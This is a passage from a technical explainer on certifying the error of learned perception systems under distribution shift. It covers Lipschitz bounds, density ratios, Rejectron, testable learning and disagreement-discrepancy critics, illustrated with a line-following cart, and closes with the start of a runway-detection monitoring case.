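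(The printed theorem omits the factor S in front of n, but its proof leads to this version.) The slope limit S must also hold everywhere within distance D.

For the cart, let R = 0.1 m, S = 0.5 and n = 0.2 m. A controller with a sensitivity of 1.2 keeps E within 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 m and D within 0.8 m, so it just satisfies the perception contract. With a sensitivity of 1.6, the error bound doubles to 1 m. At a sensitivity of 2 there is no bound, because each error may move the cart to a place where the next error is as large or larger. Engineers can restore the guarantee by designing a less sensitive controller, without changing the network. Dean and colleagues also proved that for some systems no weaker condition on the sensitivity would be enough.

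They tested the idea on synthetic images and in a driving simulator. Standard controllers steered the vehicle away from the training data until perception failed. Controllers designed with the extra condition kept the vehicle close to that data, even with a visual positioning method that may break the smoothness assumption when it fails to match landmarks.

The distance D in this theorem is between states, not images, and the theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same image. Snow violates that assumption because it can make the camera image new even when the cart is exactly where the engineers took a training picture. The cart also can't measure D as it drives, because it has no access to its true position. Engineers can therefore use the theorem to prove a bound before deployment, but not to monitor error at run time.

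### From sampling density to a closed-loop guarantee

In *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control*, Dean and Recht (2020) worked out how much data such a guarantee would take for a robot that learns to read its position from images and then follows a path.

They first show that a small average error is not enough, using an example in which perception is perfect throughout an interval except at a single point, where it reports zero. A random position almost never hits that point, so the average error inside the interval is zero. But the system's path can lead exactly to that point. The controller then acts on the false reading and pushes the system outside the interval, where perception no longer works. If the system is naturally unstable, it never returns.

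Their network substitute is simple. To estimate the position for a new image, it averages the labels of all training images within a radius γ, giving closer ones more weight. For the cart, with one coordinate to estimate, the error on a given image is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

γ·L_g + b·√(log(√s/δ) / s)

where b is the largest possible error in a training label and s is the total weight of the training images within the radius. The label errors must be random and average zero, so that they partly cancel when there are many neighbours.

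Suppose L_g = 0.02, b = 0.5 m and δ = 0.01, and halving the radius halves the number of neighbours.

| Radius γ | Weight s | Error from distance | Error from noise | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.20 m | 0.13 m | 0.33 m |
| 5 | 50 | 0.10 m | 0.18 m | 0.28 m |
| 2.5 | 25 | 0.05 m | 0.25 m | 0.30 m |

A smaller radius makes the neighbours more relevant but leaves fewer of them to average. Denser data allow a smaller radius for the same s, and so lower both terms.

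The next step is to make the data dense throughout the region the robot will use. During training, the robot uses a rough position sensor to drive itself to points spread evenly over a somewhat larger region. Nearby positions produce nearby images, by another Lipschitz assumption, so every image from the region has enough neighbours. A more elaborate version of the bound then holds, with high probability, for all images from the region at once.

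The robot must also stay within the region the training data cover. Suppose they cover 3 m on either side of the line, a cart with perfect perception would stay within 2 m, and the sensitivity is 2. Any error bound up to 0.5 m keeps the cart in this region, since 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. With a bound of 0.3 m, the cart stays within 2.6 m. The reasoning isn't circular, because the cart's position at each moment depends only on earlier errors, which occurred while it was still inside the region.

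Dean and Recht found that their bound on the performance lost to imperfect perception shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(p+4)), apart from a logarithmic factor, where T is the number of training images and p is the number of position coordinates that determine each image. Halving the bound takes 32 times as much data with one coordinate, 64 times with two and 1,024 times with six. They argue that many robotics problems have few enough coordinates for this to be practical.

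In their simulations, a drone trained on 2,000 images, taken along circles with radii of about 35 to 45 m, could follow an oval path that came within 38 m of the centre. On an oval that came within 32 m, it entered a sparsely sampled area, its errors grew, and it lost control. A car failed on a path whose positions were all well covered, because the training data included few headings at each position. The car completed the same path when it used a method that kept adding new images to its map during the drive.

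### Planning within a trusted region

In *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020) use the bound to decide where a robot may go, applying it to a learned model of how the robot moves. They use a Lipschitz constant for the error f − g, which is at most L_f + L_g but can be far smaller. If the true function rises by 0.02 m per unit in some direction and the model by 0.03 m, the error changes by only 0.01 m per unit. In one of the paper's examples, the error's constant is 0.192, every point in the region is within 0.363 of a training point, and the largest training error is 0.116. The error anywhere in the region is then at most 0.192 × 0.363 + 0.116 = 0.186.

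Their planner accepts only paths that stay inside the region and that a feedback controller can follow. In a two-dimensional test, the guaranteed tracking error was 0.215 and the worst observed was 0.199. With a planner that ignored the region, the error reached 15.2. The guarantee was looser for a simulated quadrotor, at 0.134 compared with a worst observed error of about 0.01. That is safe, but it makes the planner keep more than ten times as far from obstacles as it needed to in those runs.

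Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, extended the approach to cameras and robots with nonlinear motion. Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VISION-SLS*, controlled a real wheeled robot from its onboard images. They compressed pretrained image features into a few numbers and let the error limit vary with the robot's state, so the controller could steer the robot toward places where the camera is more informative. They calibrated that limit on data instead of deriving it from a Lipschitz constant, and the safety guarantee holds if the calibrated limit is valid.

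*To Do or Not to Do* (2026) uses a novelty score in a robot's controller. The score is the Mahalanobis distance between the features of the current view and those of the training demonstrations, and the controller steers the robot towards familiar views. The paper proves that the score changes gradually as the robot moves, assuming that the image encoder is Lipschitz. This makes the score suitable for steering, but it doesn't bound the robot's errors, because such a bound would also require the correct output to change gradually.

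### Whether data can confirm smoothness

All of these guarantees need an upper limit on how fast the truth, or the error, can change. Data can show that a proposed limit is too low. If two images 2 units apart have true offsets that differ by 0.3 m, L_g is at least 0.15, and a claimed value of 0.02 is wrong. If the 0.3 m is instead the difference between two labels that may each be off by 0.05 m, the true offsets differ by at least 0.2 m, so L_g is at least 0.10. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) corrects for noise in a similar way.

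No finite sample can show that an upper limit on L_g is high enough, because the true function may change sharply between the sampled points. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) notes that a single pair of points can make the Lipschitz constant arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. The steepest slope in the data is therefore only a lower limit on L_g. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) shows that such an estimate converges to the best constant as the data grow, but with any finite sample it may be too low, which makes the alarm distance too long. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) concludes that an upper limit can't be estimated unless every possible input has been sampled.

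Kernel norms have the same problem. In the one-point example, the fitted function has a norm of 0.61 and the true function has a norm of 1. Using the fitted norm would give a bound of 0.48 at x = 1, where the error is 0.63. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) reports that the fitted norm underestimates the true one. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) states that there are no known practical cases of turning realistic prior knowledge into a numerical limit on the norm. It proposes the weaker assumption of a Lipschitz constant instead, but according to the first paper, such a constant is about as hard to estimate.

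There are several methods for estimating a safe upper limit on the slope. Knuth and colleagues draw many pairs of inputs, record the steepest slope among them and repeat this many times. They then fit an extreme value distribution to these maxima and use its upper end, plus a margin, as the estimate. If the margin is large enough with probability 97.5% for each of the three constants they need, the guarantee holds with probability 0.975³, or about 93%. That figure is exact only in the limit of infinitely many pairs. Noise can also ruin the estimate, because two different labels for the same input imply an infinite slope.

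Dean and colleagues sample densely around each training point and add a margin to the steepest slope they find. Suppose the distance from any point in the neighbourhood to the nearest sample is at most a tenth of a certain minimum distance. An observed slope of 0.4 then becomes a limit of 0.44 + 0.1·L. They also have to assume L, a Lipschitz constant for the error. The limit is 0.54 if L = 1 and 0.94 if L = 5, so it still depends on the assumed L, although dense sampling reduces that dependence.

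Another way is to assume that the slope itself changes slowly. Along a line with samples 2 units apart, a slope that changes by at most 0.01 per unit can exceed the observed slopes by at most 0.02. Someone must then justify the 0.01. *Computationally lightweight classifiers with frequentist bounds on predictions* (2026) describes guaranteed limits on smoothness as intractable without further assumptions of this kind, and uses an estimate from the data instead. By contrast, *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) treats a known constant as a reasonable assumption because there are so many ways to estimate one. Its guarantees are deterministic only under that assumption. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, estimate a limit on the kernel norm separately for different regions, so that one difficult area doesn't make the bound too cautious everywhere.

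Sampling can establish a weaker claim. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation* gives a rule under which about 460 independent samples are enough to be 99% sure that the estimated slope limit fails for at most 1% of fresh samples. This guarantee holds only on average, and Dean and Recht's example shows that a single bad point can still matter in control.

The evidence from practice is mixed. Ataei and colleagues, who also estimate the constant from training data, found no violations of their bound on some real regression tasks. With an earlier method of theirs that has the same kind of worst-case guarantee, the true value fell outside the bound on up to 8.2% of test points. In a test with several moving vehicles, the new method lowered the collision rate from 1.8% to 1.1%, though a reader might expect a worst-case guarantee to do better.

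The best defence of the assumption comes from physics. A vehicle has limited acceleration, so its position and speed can't jump. *Data-Attributed Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2026) justifies its Lipschitz assumption this way, treating the quantity to be predicted as a smooth function of the system's state. The argument is convincing when the inputs are positions and speeds. For a camera, engineers would also have to show that moving the cart always changes the image by some minimum amount. Dean and Recht think it reasonable to assume that each position gives a unique image in surroundings with enough visible features. In the yard with two identical lines, different positions can give the same image, so no finite L_g exists.

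### Which distance to use

Even a finite L_g may be useless if the distance measure for images is poor. Suppose a 100 × 100 pixel image shows a white line 5 pixels wide on black ground, with brightness 1 for white and 0 for black. Each pixel covers 2 cm. The table gives the Euclidean distance between this image and some altered versions.

| Change | Change in true offset | Pixel distance |
|---|---|---|
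| Line moves by 1 pixel | 0.02 m | 14.1 |
| Line moves by 5 pixels | 0.10 m | 31.6 |
| Line moves by 95 pixels | 1.90 m | 31.6 |
| Ground brightens by 0.4 | none | 39.0 |

Once the old and new lines no longer overlap, moving the line further doesn't increase the distance. From the third row, L_g must therefore be at least 1.90/31.6 = 0.06. With e = 0.1 m and a tolerance of 0.5 m, the alarm distance is at most 0.4/0.06, or 6.7, even if L_f is zero. A one-pixel shift produces twice that distance. The monitor would reject every position that doesn't exactly match a training image, as well as harmless changes in lighting.

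Distance between network features might follow the offset better, but only if the features retain what the offset depends on. If the features satisfy the sensitivity condition with constant K_L, a truth with constant L_g in input space has a constant of at most L_g/K_L in feature space. With K_L = 0.5, the constant at most doubles. If a snow-filled tyre track and the painted line have the same features but different offsets, no finite constant works. Better features can also be hard to find. Dean and Recht used raw pixel distance in their simulations and saw no benefit from switching to the features of a pretrained ResNet-18.

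As with separated supports, the amount of data needed to cover a region grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With an alarm distance of 8, measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, an interval 80 units long needs 5 training points and a ten-dimensional cube with sides of that length needs about 10 million. Estimating the Lipschitz constant also takes more data as dimensions are added. In the worst-case analysis of *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019), each extra dimension multiplies the number of samples by 1/δ², up to a constant factor, where δ sets the accuracy. For δ = 0.1, 1/δ² is 100. Collecting enough data is feasible for a cart that varies only in position and heading, but light, weather and dirt on the lens each add dimensions.

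Finally, the bound limits the distance between the estimate and g(x), while the perception contract concerns the actual offset y. If the sway of the camera mount makes y differ from g(x) by up to 0.1 m, that amount must be added to the bound twice, once for the training label and once for the new image, and the alarm distance falls from 8 to 4. If the sway can exceed half a metre, the bound can't guarantee the contract at any distance, even for an image identical to one in the training set.

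## Bounding error by comparing training and test distributions

A smoothness bound limits the error on every image, but label noise can make it useless, and it needs an impractical amount of data because camera images have so many dimensions. A bound on the average error is weaker but can tolerate some label noise. Most methods for bounding average error compare the images the cart captures in use with its training images.

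### A limit on the density ratio

Suppose winter brings covariate shift and nothing else, so the conditional error rate η(x) is the same function in service as in training. Let p and q be the densities of P_X and Q_X, and let A be the set of images that the monitor accepts. If q(x) is at most B times p(x) everywhere in A, then

∫_A η(x) q(x) dx ≤ B ∫_A η(x) p(x) dx

The left side is the share of service images that the monitor accepts and the network gets wrong. The integral on the right is the same share for new images from the training distribution. If that share is 2% on the training distribution and B = 5, it is at most 10% in service. If the monitor accepts only half of the service images, the error rate among those could be as high as 20%.

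The bound covers label noise, which is part of η(x), but also multiplies it by B. In the earlier example of label noise, the network erred on 18% of loading bay images and 2% of open yard images, an average of 10% on an even mixture. If a cart moves from that mixture to the bay alone, the density ratio for bay images is 2. The bound is then 2 × 10% = 20%, close to the actual error of 18%.

The bound does not apply where the training density is zero, because no finite B exists there. A very low training density is almost as bad. If one training image in 10,000 shows snow and half of the service images do, the ratio is 5,000. Failing on every snowy image would add at most 0.01 percentage points to the network's error rate on the training distribution, and a test set of 10,000 labelled images from that distribution would contain about one snowy image to reveal the problem.

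A monitor that enforces a limit of 1.5 on this ratio would reject every image from the bay, whereas a density score ranks those images as the most familiar part of the training set. The monitor also needs service images to estimate the ratio. Engineers can train a classifier to distinguish training images from service images, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an accurate probability r that an image comes from service, the density ratio is r/(1 − r), so a ratio of 5 corresponds to r = 5/6.

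The same ratio can correct conformal prediction, which earlier used the 901st smallest of 1,000 observed gaps to set an interval around the network's estimate. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each gap by the density ratio of its image. For the cart in the bay, yard images get weight 0 and bay images get weight 2, so the 451st smallest of about 500 bay gaps sets the interval. Coverage is then 90% on average over service images. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) requires the ratio to be known, and *KMM-CP* (2026) adds that any region of inputs with zero probability under the labelled data must also have zero probability in service.

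A single large ratio can make such guarantees much looser than necessary. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), the ratio is about 21 in one region and 0.99 everywhere else. That region holds only about 1% of the test distribution, yet a bound that scales with B effectively divides the size of the labelled set by about 21.

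### Rejecting inputs on which fitting rules disagree

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, found a guarantee that needs no limit on the density ratio. They assume that one true rule labels both training and test inputs, that this rule belongs to a hypothesis class of VC dimension d, and that the labels contain no noise. The learner gets n labelled training inputs and n unlabelled test inputs, and it may refuse to answer. Their algorithm, Rejectron, has three steps:

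1. Choose a classifier from the class that makes no errors on the training data.
2. Among all other rules in the class that fit the training data perfectly, find the one that disagrees with the chosen classifier on the most test inputs still accepted.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which they disagree, now and in future, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

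The true rule also fits the training data, so it is always a candidate in step 2. When the algorithm stops, no candidate disagrees with the classifier on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so the classifier is wrong on at most that fraction.

The algorithm never rejects a training input, because all candidates agree on those, and this limits false alarms. Each round removes more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. A few rules of limited complexity therefore describe the whole rejected region. If the n training inputs, drawn at random, all fall outside a region that simple, it can't contain much of the training distribution.

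Goldwasser and colleagues make this precise with

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new test inputs that the algorithm accepts but predicts incorrectly is at most 2ε*, and the share of new inputs from the training distribution that it rejects is at most ε*. The table uses d = 10 and δ = 1%.

| Training inputs, and as many test inputs | Accepted errors, test distribution | Rejections, training distribution |
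|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | at most 57% | at most 29% |
| 100,000 | at most 20% | at most 10% |
| 1 million | at most 6.8% | at most 3.4% |
| 10 million | at most 2.3% | at most 1.2% |

Halving both limits takes somewhat more than four times as much data, because they shrink roughly with the square root of d/n. Without a shift, errors fall faster, roughly in proportion to d/n, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the slower rate is unavoidable in this setting, even with unlimited unlabelled test inputs. A VC dimension of 10 is also tiny. With a VC dimension of a million, which is modest for an image network, reducing ε* to 1% takes over two trillion training images.

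The guarantee limits rejections on the training distribution because no such limit is possible for an arbitrary test distribution. If every image after deployment shows snow, rejecting them all may be the only safe choice. But the share of test inputs that are rejected and have a density ratio of at most B is no more than B times the rejection rate on the training distribution. If B = 5 and that rate is 1%, the share is at most 5%.

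### Why the algorithm needs test inputs

Suppose a classifier must predict from the sun's angle whether glare will hide the painted line, and glare occurs within one unbroken range of angles. If none of the 1,000 training examples has glare, the glare range could still lie in any gap between neighbouring training angles. A learner that rejected every angle whose label the training data don't determine would therefore reject every new angle, including those from the training distribution.

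Given 1,000 unlabelled test angles, the learner rejects any gap that contains more than 20 of them and predicts "no glare" everywhere else. The true range fits inside a single gap, so at most 20 test predictions are wrong. If the test angles came from the training distribution, the chance that any gap would contain more than 20 of them is below 1 in 2,000.

A rejected gap may lie in the middle of the training data, where each test input looks ordinary on its own and only their concentration is suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues tested this with handwritten letters, half of them ordinary and half near-identical copies of letters that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, a network trained to decline uncertain inputs, rejected 24% of this mixture, compared with 21% of ordinary letters. It rejected 46% of a mixture in which half the letters were capitals, which were absent from its training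 data. A simple version of the new approach trained a model to tell test inputs from training inputs, and it kept both errors and false alarms low in both mixtures.

For the cart, the engineers could record images for a day, work out overnight which region to reject, and load it into the monitor the next morning. The guarantee would hold as long as new images came from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

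That simple version resembles a novelty detector, and it can fail. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives an example in which the training inputs are the east and west points of a compass, the test inputs are all four compass points, and every rule is a straight boundary through the centre. The training labels don't determine the labels of north and south, so a learner should reject those two. But opposite points always fall on opposite sides of such a boundary, so no rule in the class can separate north and south from east and west. Looking at each predicted class separately fixes this. If the classifier gives north the same label as east, a boundary through the centre can separate those two.

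### Pricing the rejections

Separate limits on errors and rejections don't specify how many rejections are worth making to avoid one error. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, return to Chow's rule, which sets this trade-off with a loss of 1 for an error and c for a rejection. Their algorithm chooses which test inputs to reject by minimizing the worst-case total loss on those inputs, given that any labeling rule that fits the training data could be the true one. It doesn't need to estimate p or q, because the calculation uses only known quantities.

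If the true rule is in the class and the labels have no noise, the expected loss per test input is at most

c · T + 2d log₂(3n) / n

Here T is the total variation distance between P_X and Q_X, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one region. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for disjoint ones. With c = 0.1, d = 10, n = 100,000 and T = 0.1, the bound is 0.010 + 0.004 = 0.014. If the distributions are disjoint, T = 1 and the bound is 0.104, slightly more than the loss from always stopping the cart.

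A second version of the bound uses the density ratio again. It replaces T with the total amount by which q exceeds k·p across all inputs, and multiplies the other term by k. For a noiseless version of the move to the loading bay, T is ½ and the first bound is 0.054. With k = 2, q never exceeds k·p, so the loss from rejections is zero and the second bound is 2 × 0.0036 ≈ 0.007. The second bound holds for all values of k at once, so users don't have to choose one.

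Kalai and Kanade also study linear regression, where the training labels may be noisy. The loss on an accepted input x is the squared difference between the estimate and the mean true value at x. For the cart, the bound would not limit how far the actual offset could be from that mean.

### Certifying a whole test distribution

Searching for the rule that disagrees most can take far too long, even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, made the task easier by letting the learner refuse the whole test distribution. After seeing labelled training inputs and unlabelled test inputs, it either rejects or returns a classifier. It must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

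- Soundness: if the learner accepts, the classifier's error rate on the test distribution is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the training and test inputs have the same distribution, the learner accepts.

The learner may reject even when the change is harmless, because completeness covers only identical training and test distributions. Acceptance bounds the average error over the test distribution, not the error on any single image. With δ = 1%, the chance that a classifier is both bad and accepted is at most 1%, but the chance that an accepted classifier is bad can be higher. For example, if 1,000 carts each go through the procedure and only ten pass, all ten could have bad classifiers without violating the guarantee.

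The number of samples needed to test whether two distributions are equal can grow exponentially with the dimension. Klivans and colleagues therefore use two methods that check only for differences that could affect rules in the class.

One approach is to count the test inputs that fall in the disagreement region, where rules close to the learned one give different answers. For example, if each rule is a straight boundary through the centre of a plane, and the training data fix its direction to within one degree, the label is uncertain only within one degree of the boundary on either side, or 4 degrees out of 360. The tester accepts if 1% of the test inputs fall in this region, even if every test input lies a thousand times further out than any training input, but rejects if 30% fall there, even if every test input has close neighbours in the training set.

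The other way to bound test error is to compare the moments of the training and test inputs. Moments are averages of products of a few coordinates, such as the mean brightness of one pixel or the mean product of two pixels' brightnesses. Suppose a polynomial of degree k fits the training labels well, and another such polynomial is close to the true rule. The square of their difference is a polynomial of degree 2k, so its average depends only on moments up to that degree. If those moments match, the two polynomials are about as close on test inputs as on training inputs. The full proof uses two polynomials that are close on average, one never above the true rule and one never below it.

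These efficient algorithms assume nothing about the test inputs, but they need the training inputs to follow a known, well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian. The computation also grows quickly with the number of coordinates. Inputs with 100 coordinates have about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4, and even a small picture has far more than 100 pixels. Klivans and colleagues proved that for some classes, including convex sets, any such learner needs time exponential in the dimension, although ordinary learning is faster.

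Assumptions about the training distribution are hard to avoid. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that without them, refusing a whole test distribution is computationally no easier than refusing single inputs. The proof uses a tester for whole distributions to build a learner that refuses single inputs. Whenever the tester rejects, it has found a difference between training and test inputs, and the algorithm uses that difference to divide the input space into regions. It continues until each region either passes the test or holds almost only training inputs or almost only test inputs. The learner then refuses inputs in the regions that hold almost only test inputs. Even problems as basic as learning a straight boundary are believed to be hard for learners that refuse single inputs, so they are believed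 to be hard for testers as well.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) brings the idea of refusing single inputs into control. It studies systems that learn from demonstrations and may stop when the dynamics have changed, much as the cart's fallback controller does.

### When every rule makes some errors

All of this becomes weaker when no rule fits perfectly. Let λ be the smallest sum of training error and test error that any single rule in the class achieves, and let f* be that rule. For any classifier h,

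test error of h ≤ training error of h + λ + discrepancy

The discrepancy is the largest amount by which any rule in the class disagrees with h more often on test inputs than on training inputs. The bound follows because the test error of h is at most its disagreement with f* on test inputs plus the test error of f*. That disagreement is at most the discrepancy plus the disagreement between h and f* on training inputs. The disagreement on training inputs is at most the training error of h plus that of f*. The training and test errors of f* add up to λ.

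Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the discrepancy, but λ depends on test labels. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan proved that no learner of the kind they study can avoid an error that grows in proportion to λ. If every label in a two-class problem is reversed between training and test but the inputs stay the same, each rule's training and test errors add up to 1. The tester still has to accept, because it sees no change in the inputs, and the certificate then gives only the trivial guarantee that the error rate is at most 100%.

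Label noise raises λ even without any shift. Suppose the best rule, f*, errs on 5% of inputs in both distributions because of noise, so λ is 10%. With a discrepancy of zero, the bound for f* is 15%, three times its real error rate. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) lowers this to 10% plus a tolerance ε by using a different training goal. The learner looks for a classifier h whose rate of disagreement with each rule in the class on test inputs is at most that rule's training error plus ε, which takes no test labels. The disagreement between h and f* is then at most f*'s training error plus ε, and adding f*'s test error bounds h's test error by λ + ε.

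The cart example needs a regression version of the guarantee because its labels are numbers. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient testers for neural networks that output a number, and they allow arbitrary label noise. Error is the root mean squared gap between estimate and label, and the guarantee again adds λ to the smallest training error. If noise gives the offsets a standard deviation of 0.25 m and some network in the class is otherwise perfect, the smallest training error is 0.25 m and λ is 0.50 m, so the certified error is 0.75 m plus ε. The method also requires a limit on how large test labels can get, which the known width of the yard supplies. The paper proves that such a limit is necessary, because a rare but enormous label can make the average error very large without changing the inputs.

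Noise does more damage when the monitor refuses single inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if the best rule errs on up to 2% of inputs in both distributions, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and rejections will both stay below 5%. (If noise flips each label independently with a probability below one half, their algorithm still works with extra data, provided that only departures from the true rule count as errors.) Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the sharpest known version of the trade-off. A monitor that rejects at most a share r of the training distribution has accepted errors of at most

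λ_test + (λ_train + smallest training error) / r + ε

where λ_train and λ_test are the two parts of λ. With 1% for each of the three errors and r = 10%, the limit is 21%. It falls to 5% only if the monitor may reject half of all familiar inputs.

The factor 1/r acts as a density ratio. The algorithm removes test inputs until, for each predicted class, every nonnegative low-degree polynomial averages at most about 1/r times as much on test inputs as on training inputs. An actual density ratio of at most 1/r would guarantee this, but the condition is much weaker because it ignores differences too fine for such polynomials to detect.

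### Searching for a harmful critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, adapted the discrepancy to the deep networks that people actually use. They keep the network fixed and train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with it on images from the training distribution and disagree with it on new images. The critic is a linear function of the network's features or of its raw class scores, which makes the search manageable. The disagreement discrepancy Δ is the critic's disagreement rate on new images minus its rate on familiar ones. With probability at least 1 − δ,

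error on new images ≤ error on familiar images + Δ + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T))

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of familiar and new images used for the measurement.

Suppose the network errs on 5% of familiar images, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of familiar images and 28% of new ones. Then Δ is 25 percentage points. With 10,000 images of each kind and δ = 1%, the last term is 3.4 points, so the bound is 33.4%. With only 68 new images, as in one of their tests, the last term would be nearly 19 points.

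The bound needs one assumption, that the network's disagreement with the true labels rises no more between familiar and new images than its disagreement with the critic does. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this should usually hold because the critic, unlike the true labels, is chosen to disagree with this particular network. They also point out that the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from sampling error.

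The tests covered 11 image datasets with many kinds of distribution shift. The last two columns show the share of cases in which the true error was no higher than the predicted error.

| Method | Average mistake, ordinary training, percentage points | Valid, ordinary training | Valid, domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% | 2% |
| Average Thresholded Confidence | 6.7 | 30% | 18% |
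| Critic on class scores, without the last term | 8.3 | 76% | 42% |
| Critic on class scores | 15.0 | 99% | 75% |
| Critic on all features | 28.1 | 100% | 100% |

The two confidence methods aim for accurate estimates rather than upper limits, so they shouldn't be expected to be valid every time. But an estimate that erred equally often in both directions would be valid about half the time, and these underestimated the error in most cases. The critic's bounds are safer but looser, and a bound that is off by 28 points on average may be of little use to an engineer deciding whether to keep driving.

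Domain-adversarial training makes the features of familiar and new images hard to tell apart, but the critic needs a difference in features to agree with the network on familiar images and disagree on new ones. In the earlier example, a summer image with the line on the left had the same features as a snowy image with the line on the right. Any critic that agrees with the network in summer must therefore agree with it in snow, so Δ is zero even though every snowy prediction is wrong. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this weakness before they measured it.

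The bound therefore depends heavily on the choice of critics. If they are complex enough to recognise snow and reverse the answer there, Δ can reach 100 points and the bound is useless, but if they are too simple, the true error may exceed the bound. A poorly trained critic has the same effect as one that is too simple, and *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) argues that current training objectives do not necessarily produce the most harmful critic. *ODD* (2025) adds a λ term to extend the bound to cases in which the true labelling rule changes.

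### Disagreement instead of distance

Except for the plain density-ratio bound, these methods depend on how much the models that fit the training data can disagree about test inputs. This disagreement is different from novelty. Suppose the glare classifier has four training examples, with glare at sun angles of 30° and 50° and no glare at 20° or 60°.

| New angle | Distance to nearest training angle | Answers that fit the training data |
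|---|---|---|
| 25° | 5° | Glare or no glare |
| 55° | 5° | Glare or no glare |
| 40° | 10° | Glare |
| 90° | 30° | No glare |

Glare occurs over a single continuous range of angles, so it must be present at 40° and absent at 90°. A score based on distance from the training data would flag 90°, even though the answer there is certain, and accept 25°, where glare may or may not occur.

The hypothesis class determines which inputs are uncertain. If all that is known about the true offset is its Lipschitz constant L_g, functions that fit an exact training label can differ by up to 2·L_g·d at an input a distance d away. Distance is then the right measure of disagreement, which justifies a novelty monitor based on it. This justification does not hold for a class that extrapolates, such as single ranges or straight boundaries.

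Rejectron and the critic search for a model that fits the training data but disagrees with the original model as much as possible on the test inputs. Low disagreement is much better evidence of low error than agreement among several trained networks, which may all make the same mistake. This holds only if the search is thorough and the true function is one of the candidates or disagrees with the original model no more than they do.

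### What unlabelled images can check

Every guarantee in this family requires both a condition on the inputs and a condition on the labels. Unlabelled service images can help check only the condition on the inputs.

| Assumption | What unlabelled service images can show |
|---|---|
| The discrepancy for a given class is small | Can confirm or refute it, given enough images and computing time |
| The density ratio is at most B | Can refute it, but can't confirm it for every image |
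| The relation between images and offsets is unchanged | Can neither confirm nor refute it |
| One rule in the class does well in training and in service | Nothing about service, though labelled training data can refute the training half |
| The truth is no more harmful than the best critic | Can't confirm it |

Engineers can refute a limit on the density ratio by finding one region where service images are too common relative to training images. If a region holds 100 of 10,000 service images and 2 of 10,000 training images, the ratio there is around 50, and a limit of B = 5 is almost certainly false. Confirming a limit is harder, because the ratio could be enormous in regions too small for any sample to reveal. This matters less for methods such as the moment test, which only require the two distributions to be indistinguishable using rules in the class.

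Unlabelled images cannot show whether the covariate shift assumption holds, which is that the relation between image and offset is the same in training and test. Any set of test images is consistent with that relation having changed or stayed the same. Ben-David and colleagues' impossibility results show that, even if the assumption held, it would not be enough on its own to bound the test error.

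Suppose the painted line starts to appear 30 pixels further to one side, which is 0.6 m at 2 cm per pixel. The cart may have been running 0.6 m off its usual course, in which case the relation is intact and the estimates are right. Or a knock may have turned the camera, in which case every estimate is off by 0.6 m. The images could be the same in both cases. If the camera has turned, the controller would also remove the shift from the images by steering until the line was back in its usual place. The images would then match the training distribution, and any test that satisfies completeness would have to accept them, even though the cart would be running 0.6 m to the side of the line.

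## Checking a monitor against labelled data: a runway detection case

A few images with measured offsets would show whether the cart had drifted or its camera had turned, which unlabelled images could not. Labels can also show how many of a monitor's rejections were errors. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the runway detection study mentioned earlier, gives enough detail for such a check. In it, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues tested a novelty monitor and two others on a detector meant to help aircraft land.

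### The detector and its monitors

An aircraft can calculate its position during landing from where the runway appears in a camera image, but a program first has to find the runway. Dario and colleagues used YOLOv5-n, a small neural network that draws a box around each runway it finds. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a box that did not match the labelled box. Two boxes match if their overlap is at least 70% of the area they cover together. If the labelled box is 100 pixels wide, a box of the same size can sit up to 17 pixels to one side and still match.

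The images came from LARD, a public data set of landing approaches, and were made with Google Earth Studio. The researchers removed about a third of the 12,212 training images because these lay outside the range of positions and angles for which the system was designed. They trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. Keeping the runways separate matters because images of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have put near-copies of training images into the test set.

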